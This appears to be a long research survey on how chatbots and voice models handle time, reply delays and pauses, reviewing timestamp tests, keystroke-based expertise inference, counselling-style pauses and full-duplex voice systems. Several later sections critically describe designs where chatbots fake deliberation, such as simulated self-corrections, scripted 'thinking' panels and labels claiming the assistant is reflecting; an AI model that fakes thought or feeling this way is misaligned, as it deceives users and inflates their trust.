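| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 92.4% | 30.5% | 2.0% |

Most models could work out the time when asked but failed to use it unprompted. Claude Opus 5 was the only one to catch more than half of the broken rules. It also gave the most false alarms, though these were still rare, so part of its lead comes from warning more readily.

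The way a model is given the time also matters. Models caught 18.6% of broken rules when they had only the current time, and about twice as many when every message had a timestamp. Anthropic's published prompts contain a single clock reading, which is the arrangement that did worse. When the conversation contained no times, a careful assistant would have asked how long it had been, but the models asked in 3.7% of their replies.

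In a separate set of 33 scenarios, models caught 33.2% of broken rules from timestamps and 62.6% when the system prompt stated the elapsed time. That improvement is far larger than the one Cheng and colleagues found. Newer models may account for some of the difference. The tasks also differ, since a fasting rule includes a number to compare with the elapsed time, but an agent isn't told how long a hotel price stays valid.

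Language models graded the replies in both sets. A human who graded a sample from the main set agreed with them only moderately, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between Opus 5 and the rest is too large to be a grading error.

### When the date has passed but the outcome is unknown

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user returns to a conversation after weeks away. In one example, a user books a health check for 6 May and is advised to fast beforehand. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The booking is unchanged in the conversation, but the fasting advice no longer applies.

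The researchers collected 940 responses from five models, mostly Chinese-developed, using scenarios written in Chinese. The models could call a clock and did so in 157 of 168 responses, but many answers still included advice to prepare for the appointment. In some cases, the model's written reasoning included the fact that the date had passed, but the final answer did not take this into account.

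Putting the current date in the request reduced the error. Adding a line that compared the two dates and stated whether the appointment had passed removed it completely. But the models then often made a different mistake and assumed that the user had attended. Knowing the time isn't enough to tell whether the user attended the appointment, missed it or moved it.

If a user takes 45 seconds to answer a question, software could calculate that this user normally answers such questions in five seconds and give the model that comparison. The model would probably make more use of it than of two timestamps, but would still have to guess why the user waited. Flagging the delay more plainly may also make the model more likely to settle on an explanation.

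### Estimating time from text

A model without timestamps might try to infer time from the amount of text. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six open-weight models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair took longer to generate. They told the models that generation speed was constant, so the longer reply was correct. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 92%.

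In the next test, added timestamps contradicted the lengths, so that the longer reply had supposedly taken less time. The two models trained for extended reasoning followed the timestamps and were right at least 98% of the time. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy fell to 27%, mostly because it still judged by length.

Length is a reasonable guide to how long a machine took to write something, but a poor guide to how long a person took. As Wang and colleagues point out, a user may think for a long time and send a few words, or paste a long passage in an instant. In the resignation example, the short reply "ok yes" took a minute.

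Another experiment added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 test questions. Answers became 5 to 11% shorter on average, depending on the question set, with little or no loss of accuracy. Models can therefore adapt when a user mentions being short of time. But the models may have taken "quickly" to mean "briefly", and the test didn't require them to notice hurry from the user's behaviour.

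In the last experiment, each model played a game where it had to reach a bomb on an eight-by-eight grid, and every 500 tokens of reasoning took five seconds off the countdown. Two of the four models wrote less per move as time ran out. One was brief throughout, and the other cut its reasoning after the first move even in a version without a countdown.

Models are also bad at judging their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models from four families overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for work that took seconds. This concerns the model's running time, not the user's delays, but it is another reason to leave timekeeping to the surrounding software.

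### Predicting when a reply should come

People often delay messages because they are busy with something they have just mentioned. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *From What to Respond to When to Respond*, trained a model called TIMER to imitate this. If its character has said it is going to shower, the model should predict a delay of perhaps 20 minutes and then write a message that makes sense after the shower.

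The researchers scored how well models separated immediate replies from delayed ones in 324 test conversations. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses delays or predicts too many. TIMER scored 0.791, compared with 0.326 for GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model. GPT-4o's main error was inserting delays where none belonged.

The comparison gives TIMER an advantage because its training data closely resembled the test. Language models wrote both the test conversations and the 55,000 training conversations to the same specification, and the prompts for the training set included examples from the test set. The result therefore doesn't show how TIMER would do with real messages. Human judges also found its individual replies less natural than GPT-4o's.

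The work is more useful here for its survey of real messages. In 12.7 million replies from Korean messaging collections, about 40% arrived after a measurable delay, or 24% if delays of up to a minute count as immediate. Jang and colleagues wanted to isolate delays caused by an activity under discussion, but found no mechanical way to separate them from delays due to absence, the platform or social habits, so they used invented conversations. Anyone training a model to recognise reluctance from reply delays would face the same difficulty, because message logs don't record why a reply was delayed.

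### Guessing expertise from typing

*ExPerT* avoided this difficulty by asking users to rate their own knowledge of the topic, which the model then had to infer. It recruited 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business, with an average age of 23. Each student spent 25 minutes on a task in each of the three subjects, asking a chatbot questions on a laboratory computer. Before sending each query, the student rated their knowledge as Novice, Beginner, Intermediate, Proficient or Expert. This produced 1,270 rated queries.

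Software then described the typing of each word with twelve numbers. It measured how long the student held each key and took four measures of the time between one key and the next, such as from press to press or from release to press. The average and spread of these five measures gave ten of the numbers, and the other two were the number of backspaces and the typing speed. GPT-4.1 received these numbers as text along with the query. It also received ten other queries from the same student, with their typing data and the student's own ratings, and had to guess the rating for the new query.

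The error is the average distance between the guess and the student's rating, so guessing "Beginner" for a "Proficient" query counts as two:

| Method | Average error in levels |
|---|---|
| Text and typing | 0.398 |
| Text only | 0.488 |
| Typing only | 0.790 |
| Always guessing "Novice" | 0.95 |
| IDL, the best earlier method tested | 1.162 |

The figure for always guessing "Novice" follows from the number of queries at each level. Students rated 651 queries as Novice, 245 as Beginner, 209 as Intermediate, 120 as Proficient and 45 as Expert, so this guess would be wrong by

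(245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270 = 1,203 / 1,270 ≈ 0.95 levels.

The paper's headline result is a 65.7% reduction in error, from IDL's 1.162 to 0.398. IDL is a weak baseline because it did worse than guessing "Novice" every time, and it ran on LLaMA-2-7B, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4.1. Comparing the combined version with the text-only version shows what typing contributes. Adding typing data lowered the error by 0.09 levels, or about 18%, which is equivalent to being one level closer on one query in eleven.

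Even this comparison changes more than the typing data, because the instructions differ too. In the combined version, GPT-4.1 had instructions to start from the student's usual level, as shown by the ten rated examples, and ordinarily to move at most one level from it. In the text-only version, it had instructions only to compare the new query with the examples. Starting from a person's usual level is a good strategy with or without typing data, so it may account for some of the 18%.

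Another test suggests that the typing data helped. When the researchers replaced the word-by-word summaries with raw timings for every key, the error rose to 0.483, almost the same as with text only. If better instructions alone explained the improvement, the combined version should have kept its advantage, although the long lists of numbers may also have worsened the model's answers. The cleanest test would keep the instructions the same and shuffle the typing data between queries.

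In the same series of tests, a single summary of the whole query gave an error of 0.410, barely worse than 0.398 with separate figures for each word. This matters for privacy because linking a hesitation to a particular word added little, at least for this task.

The researchers illustrate the benefit of typing data with a student who asked the chatbot for everything about two methods of scheduling computer processes. From the text alone, GPT-4.1 guessed "Novice" because the request was so broad. With the typing data, it guessed "Expert", which matched the student's rating, and cited the fluent typing of the technical terms as a reason. But it also cited an earlier query by the same student that was rated "Expert", so the example can't show which clue made the difference.

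Fluent typing misled the model in another case. A chemistry student who rated themselves a Beginner typed a question about spectroscopy smoothly, and the typing-only version guessed "Proficient".

### Did the answers improve?

In the first satisfaction study, students rated ordinary answers at 3.71 out of 5 and answers adapted to their expertise at 4.36. The chatbot adapted these answers to the level the student had just reported, not to a level inferred from typing, so the study doesn't test the typing data.

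In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers to 522 of their old queries:

| Answer adapted to | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.59 |
| Level inferred from text and typing | 3.98 |
| Level the student reported | 4.01 |

This is good evidence that the students preferred answers suited to their knowledge, and that an inferred level worked about as well as a reported one. But none of the answers were adapted to a level inferred from text alone. The text-only guesses were less than a tenth of a level worse on average, so answers based on them might have pleased the students just as much.

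The reported level also came from a single on-screen question. On these results, inferring the level instead would save the user a click but require recording every key press. Inference could be more useful where users are bad at judging their own knowledge, but the experiment can't show that because it measured accuracy against the students' own judgement.

Typing data is hardest to use with a new user. Examples from other students worked less well than the student's own, and when all participants typed the same paragraph, their timings differed significantly. (These differences also make it possible to identify people by their typing.) A chatbot would need to collect samples of a person's typing, along with some accurate information about what they know, before it could interpret their next message properly.

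### Other explanations for slow typing

The ExPerT researchers warn that fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a different device could produce the same patterns as a lack of knowledge. All their participants used laboratory computers, but ordinary users switch between laptops and phones, and a model that ignored the switch might conclude that they knew less than before. Slow or uneven typing may also be normal for people with a motor impairment, and the researchers acknowledge the risk of bias against them.

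Language is another likely cause. At least one query in the study mixed English with Korean, and someone writing in a second language may hesitate over a word they understand. Even in their first language, people may hesitate over how to spell a technical term.

The experiment's design may have been another cause. Students had printed instructions and couldn't paste text. One query that a student rated as Novice repeats phrases from the business task almost word for word, including "Elimination of investments in subsidiaries against equity". GPT-4.1 treated the 39 backspaces recorded for the word "accounting" as a sign of hesitation about the subject, but the student might have been copying from paper and losing their place. In ordinary use, they would probably have pasted the phrase, leaving almost no typing to analyse.

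Researchers were trying to infer emotions from typing before modern chatbots existed. In 2011, Clayton Epp, Michael Lippold and Regan Mandryk published a study on identifying emotional states from keystroke timing. Nazmul Haque Nahin and colleagues combined typing with analysis of the text in 2014, and Agata Kołakowska returned to emotion recognition from typing in 2015. ExPerT adapts its measures from these three studies.

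If the same keystroke measures can vary with emotion, tiredness and knowledge, a slowly typed word doesn't show which one caused the delay. Given the same key presses, a system built to detect stress will tend to report stress, while one built to detect lack of expertise will tend to report that instead. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to record several of these states at once in the same people, on the devices they normally use.

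### Waiting for a pause before suggesting code

Programming assistants can make use of a pause without knowing its cause. Many of them propose the next piece of code while the programmer is typing, and a proposal that appears in the middle of a word is mostly a nuisance. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, tried three ways of timing these proposals with nine developers over two months:

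| When the suggestion appeared | Suggestions | Accepted | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every key press | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| After a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| After an adaptive pause | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The adaptive system estimated whether the developer was writing new code or looking for errors, based on a minute of activity and the changes to the code. It kept the wait between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds for writing and between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds for looking for errors, because developers typed more slowly when looking for errors. Within those limits, it shortened the wait when the developer had accepted more suggestions in the last minute and lengthened it when they had accepted fewer.

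Most of the improvement, 10.5 of the 13.7 percentage points, came from adding a fixed pause, and the adaptive system added the other 3.2. That 3.2-point gain is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the calculation treats over two thousand suggestions as independent even though they went to the same nine people. The phases also ran one after another, so the developers may have improved with practice, and the adaptive phase allowed longer pauses than the fixed one.

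The system stopped showing many suggestions that developers had no time to read, which raises the acceptance rate even if the model's code is no better. It does save computing, since model calls per accepted suggestion fell from 20.4 to 5.4. The nine volunteers, who came from one research environment and mostly wrote Python, may also be unusually patient with an experimental tool.

Still, this is the most practical use of pauses in any of these experiments. A break in typing gives the developer a chance to read a suggestion whatever the reason for the break, so the assistant doesn't have to determine whether it came from doubt, boredom or a sip of coffee. If the assistant guesses wrong, the developer loses only the time it takes to glance at the suggestion.

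### What a test for reluctant agreement would need

The 45-second pause before "ok yes" is harder to interpret, because the user may have been having doubts or may have been on the phone. Neither ExPerT nor the timestamp experiments tested whether timing data lets an assistant tell which in chat.

A direct test could borrow ExPerT's design and correct its weaknesses. A chatbot would propose actions, people would accept or decline, and those who accepted would then report privately how willing they had been. Researchers would compare predictions of that willingness from the words alone with predictions from the words and the reply delay, using the same instructions for both. They could then add keystroke data, which is more intrusive to collect, to see whether it improves the predictions further. The proposals would need real consequences, since few people agonise over hypothetical decisions.

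Even a fairly accurate detector could raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who agree are reluctant, and that the detector flags 7 of them but also 18 of the other 90. Of the 25 people flagged, 18 would have meant their "yes". In the Hear2Act experiments, the hesitation label given to models was always correct, so the gains there are closer to an upper limit than to what typing data would deliver.

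## How should a chatbot's own pauses and silences work?

People in small experiments have liked chatbots that pause, reply briefly or interject while the user is typing. But those experiments usually changed the chatbot's wording along with its timing, and in a study of more than 300,000 conversations, users showed no detectable preference for slower answers. The best reason for a chatbot to pause is to give the user time to do something. Pauses that suggest thought or feeling that never took place are the hardest to justify.

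### Why every message gets a full answer

Because pressing send ends the user's turn, a chatbot replies at once and in full, even if the user had more to say. Someone might type "I had an awful day at work" and mean to go on. A friend might say "oh no" and wait. A chatbot typically responds within seconds with sympathy, several suggestions and a question, which the user then has to respond to or ignore.

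Replies may be long partly because of how people judge models. When people compare two answers in blind tests, both length and accuracy influence their votes, according to research cited in *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). Developers who train on such votes may be rewarding length. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists overly verbose replies and excessive follow-up questions among manipulative design patterns because they can prolong a conversation. A long reply can also have an innocent purpose, such as covering several things the user might have meant.

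Developers can shorten replies with an instruction to the model and delay them with a few lines of code. Waiting before generating a reply is harder, because the software has to determine when to hold off running the model after the user has pressed send.

### Learning pauses from counsellors

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, tried to build a chatbot that times its replies as a good listener would. Three researchers studied ten YouTube videos of real or simulated counselling, each 20 to 60 minutes long, and noted what the client had just said, how long the counsellor stayed silent and what came next. They sorted 289 instances into five strategies, and their chatbot then used the same five:

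| Strategy | When it applies | Pause | Share in the videos | Share of the chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective silence | The person describes an experience or feeling | 1–2 seconds, within the reply | 21% | 16% |
| Facilitative silence | The person is vague or trails off | 2–3 seconds | 31% | 34% |
| Empathic silence | The person is hopeless, self-critical or full of emotion | 2–15 seconds | 16% | 26% |
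| Holding space | The person is in intense distress | 3–16 seconds | 2% | 2% |
| Immediate response | The person wants information or advice | None | 29% | 22% |

The five strategies divide into eight actions. For each message, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the conversation so far, chose one action and set the length of the pause. A second prompt told GPT-4o how to write a reply for that action. For example, if a user wrote that work was "just a bit tiring sometimes", the whole reply might be "A bit tiring sometimes?" The program also added short breaks at punctuation marks, with one to two seconds at an ellipsis.

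The counsellors could see and hear their clients, whereas GPT-4o chose its pauses from the words alone. It could detect that someone had trailed off only if they typed something like "um...". Under a separate timing rule, if the user did nothing for 60 seconds, the chatbot sent a short message such as "I'm still here if you want to continue."

Two researchers later judged that the model had chosen the right action for 86% of 426 messages. It did better in conversations about careers (91%) than about relationships (81%).

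### What the pauses changed

Fifty people took part, 25 with the pausing chatbot and 25 with a control version. The control version also used GPT-4o, but it replied as soon as the system allowed and had only a general instruction to be supportive. Everyone had two conversations of at least ten minutes. In one they played a worker with burnout, and in the other someone whose partner had become distant. The results below compare the pausing chatbot with the control:

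| Participants' rating | Career support | Relationship support |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Higher (p = 0.011) | Higher (p = 0.039) |
| Smoothness | Higher (p = 0.024) | Higher (p = 0.010) |
| Interactivity | Higher (p = 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Quality of listening | Higher (p = 0.016) | No significant difference |
| Affective trust (feeling cared for) | Higher (p = 0.024) | No significant difference |
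| Cognitive trust (confidence in the advice) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the career conversations, average ratings for listening were 5.74 out of 7 with the pauses and 5.05 without, and those for affective trust were 5.45 with and 4.73 without. Jiang and colleagues suggest that signs of deliberation matter more when people want practical advice as well as comfort. They may be right, but a significant result in one scenario and not in the other doesn't show that the pauses worked better in the first. The table also contains twelve comparisons, and under the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons, only the result for interactivity would remain significant. That rating came from a single question about whether the chatbot's pace felt interactive.

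People who used the pausing chatbot also took more turns and used more emotion words and first-person pronouns, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as greater engagement and openness. However, they counted total uses of these words, which tend to rise with the number of messages a person sends. The chatbot's style probably also produced some of the extra turns, since a reply like "And because..." almost requires another message.

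The main difficulty is that the two chatbots differed in wording as well as timing. The pausing version had instructions to reflect feelings back, ask gentle questions and sometimes write only a few words. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to compare the meaning of the replies and found no significant difference between the groups. But the replies varied so much within each group that the comparison could easily have missed a difference in manner. The experiment therefore supports combining short, reflective replies with pauses. Measuring what the pauses add would require a group that received the same short replies without them.

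Participants disagreed about the pauses. One compared them to a faint breath that "makes me feel the other person is there", and another liked being able to start typing while a slow reply was still appearing. But one participant forgot what they were going to say, and another wondered if the system was broken. All 50 participants had an East Asian cultural background, and Jiang and colleagues warn that the same silences could suggest indifference or awkwardness in other cultures.

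### Does a slower reply seem better?

Well before current models, developers delayed chatbot replies to imitate the time a person would need to answer. In *Faster is Not Always Better* (2018), Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues found that delays that varied from message to message made a chatbot seem more human and left users more satisfied. In the group's later study of 202 participants, *Opposing Effects of Response Time* (2022), the effect of a delay depended on whether people had used a chatbot before. Since more than a billion people now use AI, the results for experienced users are probably the better guide to how people would react today.

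In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and a GPT-4o assistant that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness of the answers, out of 7 | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
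| Participants who noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |

People also found the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Their trust in the information and the number of prompts they sent did not differ significantly. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. So a wait can make an answer seem more considered, but only by about a third of a point, and the longest wait added almost nothing.

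The benefit of waiting is harder to find outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site saved money by reusing stored answers for some repeated questions, chosen at random. A fresh answer appeared gradually, typically over 4.3 seconds, while a stored one typically filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds. The study compared 265 texts that received votes in both forms. Counting only votes that picked a winner, these texts won 57% when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

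But among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did no better. Chen and colleagues used delays caused by busy servers and ruled out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. Doubling the wait for the first answer also made people less likely to ask a second question, by 1.3 percentage points from a base of 22%.

People therefore seem to value seeing text unfold more than waiting for it. They may take the unfolding text as a sign of effort or just find it easier to read than a sudden block, but we can't tell which from the votes. If ease of reading explains this preference, a chatbot could display text at a comfortable pace without pretending anything.

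### Simulated typing and interruptions

Some designs imitate hesitation and self-correction as well as delay. *Beyond Words*, a 2024 conference paper that its authors posted online in October 2025, describes one based on ChatGPT. The program first obtains the complete answer from the model, then displays it character by character, varying the pauses at random and making edits at randomly chosen places. For instance, it may type a synonym and replace it with the intended word, or add an unnecessary word and delete it.

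Participants compared three versions of this chatbot. Their favorite was the one that both paused and edited itself, which they described as natural and thoughtful. They least liked the one that only paused, calling it "dumb" and "robotic", while the ordinary fast version seemed "unreal" to many. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that pauses need a visible explanation to make a good impression. Here the explanation was false, because the edits had nothing to do with any doubt about the answer and showed users changes of mind that never happened. In the Facebook chats, Isla really had changed her mind when she deleted a message to Joe, but he saw none of it.

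OverlapBot changes the order of turns instead. In *Text Overlap*, Kim, Chang and Bak (2025) first had seven pairs of people chat for ten minutes while seeing each other's text as it was typed, not just a typing indicator. Participants typed "yeah" or "got it" while the other person was still writing, and sometimes answered a question before it was complete.

Kim and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, to do the same. As the user types, the model decides whether to wait, send an acknowledgement or answer. If someone types that they can't remember who directed a film, it can supply a name before they finish. Its F1 score for deciding when to respond was 0.65, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o.

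Eighteen people tried both OverlapBot and a conventional chatbot:

| Average | Conventional chatbot | OverlapBot |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Chatbot's turns | 7.3 | 16.9 |
| Length of a user's message | 62 | 43 |
| Length of a chatbot's message | 178 | 133 |

Participants found OverlapBot more immersive and efficient than the conventional chatbot, though some thought its answers were less structured. Its messages were shorter, but it sent so many that it produced roughly 50% more text per minute, while users wrote about the same amount with both. Letting a chatbot interject therefore doesn't necessarily give users more room to contribute. The two chatbots also differed in both interface and model, since the conventional one used Llama 3 without the extra training.

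An interjection does have one advantage over a simulated hesitation, which is that it responds to something the user is really typing. To make this possible, the software has to pass unsent text to the model, including words the user may go on to delete. (Voice models can offer acknowledgements such as "mm-hm" without seeing any typing.)

### Time to think, or a show of thinking?

The case for pacing comes from counselling, where silence is a skill. Doctors can learn to use it deliberately, and patients don't usually see a practised silence as a trick. Jiang and colleagues argue that instant, lengthy answers crowd out users' thoughts, and that slower, shorter ones give them room to reflect. On this view, it matters little that software produces the pause if the pause helps.

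Critics object that the pause implies the chatbot is thinking. Tan and colleagues cite a classification of deceptive designs that calls hesitation or slow pacing "performative deliberation" when it simulates mental effort. They worry that novices may trust slow answers too much, and point out that users can't check how long the computer needed. A counsellor who stays silent as a technique is still listening and probably thinking, while a program that holds back its reply until a timer runs out is doing nothing comparable.

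One participant in Jiang and colleagues' study asked a chatbot whether they could check their partner's phone. The chatbot answered slowly and advised against it, which the participant found more convincing than a quick answer would have been. The advice was sensible, but the same pause could have made bad advice more convincing too. So far there is little evidence that delays alone make people more confident in what a chatbot tells them, since neither Tan and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues found a significant effect on that kind of trust.

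Scripted thoughts shown as text may have a stronger effect. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe personal problems to a chatbot. Some saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the answer. One version of the panel displayed promises of empathy and a safe environment, and another displayed promises of expert, evidence-based guidance. The advice came from the same prompt in every version, so the promises did not influence it.

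Compared with no panel, the emotional panel raised perceived empathy from 46 to 56 out of 100, and the expert panel raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. One participant believed the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances". Others called the sympathy fake, or were disappointed when ordinary advice followed it. The group without a panel also had no five-second wait. However, the two panels lasted equally long but had different effects, so their words mattered.

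Whether a pause gives the user time depends largely on what they can do during it. In speech, a listener's silence lets the speaker continue. In text chat, users can already take as long as they like before writing, so a delay after they press send helps them only if they can still add to the message or withdraw it. The interface in Tan and colleagues' experiment disabled sending and editing during the wait, and only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay described using it productively, for example to plan their next question.

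The clearest example of a useful pause is in Jiang and colleagues' "holding space" strategy. The chatbot suggests that a distressed user take a deep breath, inhaling for three seconds and exhaling for three, and then stays silent before continuing. The user knows what the silence is for and can use it. During some other pauses, however, the screen displayed "Assistant is reflecting quietly" when the program was only waiting. It could have displayed a neutral label such as "Waiting...", which the chatbot already used for other pauses.

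### Would telling users change the effect?

A chatbot can explain a delay without admitting that it is artificial. In *Explaining the Wait*, an online study with 194 people, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested text that justified a chatbot's reply time. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." raised perceived transparency and trust. Such a message is informative if the computer is busy, but if the developer has added the delay for effect, it makes the deception worse, even though users may feel better informed.

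Jiang and colleagues hid their strategies from users because they feared that revealing them would break immersion and make the chatbot seem mechanical. They may be right, but their experiment had no group that knew about the added pauses, and neither did those by Tan and colleagues or Cox and colleagues. A direct test would give everyone the same replies with the same pauses, and tell half of them beforehand that the software adds the pauses on purpose. Telling people should reduce any benefit that depends on believing the chatbot is thinking hard or feels concern, but not any benefit from having time to read or calm down.

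## Do voice systems that listen continuously recover what text loses?

Voice models that listen continuously receive the silence before an answer, which a transcript leaves out, but little evidence so far shows that they interpret it. In the most direct test involving a hesitant acceptance, giving two small speech models the user's audio raised their success rate by less than one percentage point. Products built on continuous models also convert the conversation into written messages for other software, which can remove the timing again.

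### Three designs and one late "yes"

Suppose the assistant in the resignation example speaks instead of typing. It asks "Shall I send the resignation letter now?", and the user says "yes" after two seconds of silence. The system's design determines what reaches the model.

The oldest design is a *cascade* of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). If the user pauses before saying "yes", the language model receives only the word, without the pause or the tone of voice. Recognisers also tend to drop "ums".

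Developers can design a cascade to keep some of the silence. *DuplexCascade* (2026) divides the conversation into short intervals and inserts a marker for each one in which the recogniser produces no text. The language model would therefore get a row of silence markers before "yes", but no tone of voice. The model can also label a user who goes quiet after a reply as probably thinking, in which case the system does nothing.

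The second design uses a single model that takes in and produces sound, plus a small separate program that detects when the user has stopped speaking. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, and OpenAI still offers the design to developers through its Realtime API. The model can detect that a "yes" is flat or shaky, but it receives only the audio that the separate program selects.

OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes a default detector that marks the end of a turn after 500 ms of silence and includes 300 ms of sound from before the user began to speak. Developers can change both settings. According to the reference for OpenAI's Ruby library, the sound sent to the model begins where that extra 300 ms begins. The model therefore receives only the last 0.3 of the two seconds before "yes". If the user had answered after 300 ms, an ordinary gap, the model would have received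 much the same recording.

The detector can also cut a hesitant answer in two. If a user says "Well", pauses for more than half a second and then adds "Okay", the detector ends the turn at "Well" and the model starts replying to that. OpenAI's alternative detector estimates from the user's words whether they have finished, so it waits longer after a trailing "ummm", up to a maximum of two, four or eight seconds depending on the setting. It treats hesitation only as a sign that more words are coming.

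A full-duplex model doesn't need such a detector. It takes in sound continuously, including while it is speaking and while nobody is. If the user pauses for two seconds before saying "yes", the model processes that silence as it happens.

| Design | What reaches the model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The written word "yes" | The gap and the tone of voice |
| Speech model with a turn detector (OpenAI's default settings) | 0.3 seconds of silence, then "yes" as sound | The other 1.7 seconds of the gap |
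| Full-duplex model | Two seconds of silence, then "yes" as sound | Nothing audible |

### Silence as part of the sequence

The AI company Thinking Machines announced a full-duplex system on 11 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes how it works. The model takes in 200 ms of sound, video or text, produces 200 ms of output, and repeats. While the user is talking, most of that output is silence. Input and output go into one sequence of tokens, so each position in the sequence corresponds to a moment in time.

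Ten slices of silence would separate the question from the "yes", unlike in text chat. The company says the model has a direct sense of elapsed time and tracks whether a speaker is thinking, correcting themselves or inviting a response.

A model that has to produce output five times a second can't reason for long. For harder tasks, it sends the whole conversation to a slower model in the background, keeps talking, and uses the results as they arrive.

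Thinking Machines compared its model, TML-Interaction-Small, with versions of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, Google's Gemini Live and Alibaba's Qwen. The first two columns come from versions of Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used set of tests. The last column shows how well each model follows spoken instructions over several turns.

| Model | Delay before replying | Interaction score | Following instructions |
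|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 26.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s | 48.3 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s | 45.5 | 36.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 37.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 s | 39.0 | Not given |

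The company made this comparison itself, before OpenAI released a full-duplex model. The 0.40-second delay is close to the gap between turns in human conversation. The interaction score covers four situations in which speech overlaps: the user interrupts, says something like "mm-hm", talks to someone else, or has other voices in the background. A lead of more than 20 points is impressive, but none of these situations involves interpreting a late or reluctant answer.

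The company also built its own tests of time awareness. In one example, a user practising breathing exercises asks for a reminder every four seconds. A model can pass this test by keeping accurate time, without inferring anything from how long a person takes to speak.

Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, points out that smaller full-duplex models such as Moshi already listened and spoke in tiny slices of time. He thinks the real advance is the new model's size (276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time) and the addition of video. He suspects that the background model was added partly to improve benchmark results. It raised the score on one reasoning test from 75.7% to 96.5%.

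Keeping every second of silence also uses up the model's context, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that very long sessions remain difficult. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) replayed 40 recorded conversations to other full-duplex models. In the baseline runs, the models typically fell into a long silence at about nine minutes, a failure that a user could mistake for tactful listening, and began producing gibberish at about 13 minutes.

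### GPT-Live and the return of separate messages

OpenAI released its full-duplex model, GPT-Live, on 8 July 2026 and made it the basis of ChatGPT Voice. The model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, or stay quiet while the user thinks. It passes harder questions to a text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5.

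In OpenAI's tests, people who had matched conversations of five to ten minutes strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which opened the model to other companies in September, reports that it scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. It also cites the language-learning company Speak, where the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems did. Fewer interruptions give learners more time to find a word in a foreign language, even if the model can't identify why they paused.

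OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the models as able to follow pauses and changes of pace and to choose in the moment whether to respond or keep listening. Neither the system card nor the July announcement includes a test of whether GPT-Live treats a late "yes" differently from an immediate one.

Continuous sound suits the voice model, but much of the software around it was built for chat. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that ChatGPT's conversation display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety infrastructure still work with separate user and assistant messages. A server therefore divides the stream into messages, using partial transcripts and timing to infer who is speaking. It treats the newest message as provisional and finalises it once its speaker has been talking for long enough. A brief "mm hmm" from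 the assistant may not become a message.

Timing helps determine where one message ends and the next begins, but the finished message mainly records words. Uberti and Malkani don't specify whether it also records how long a gap lasted.

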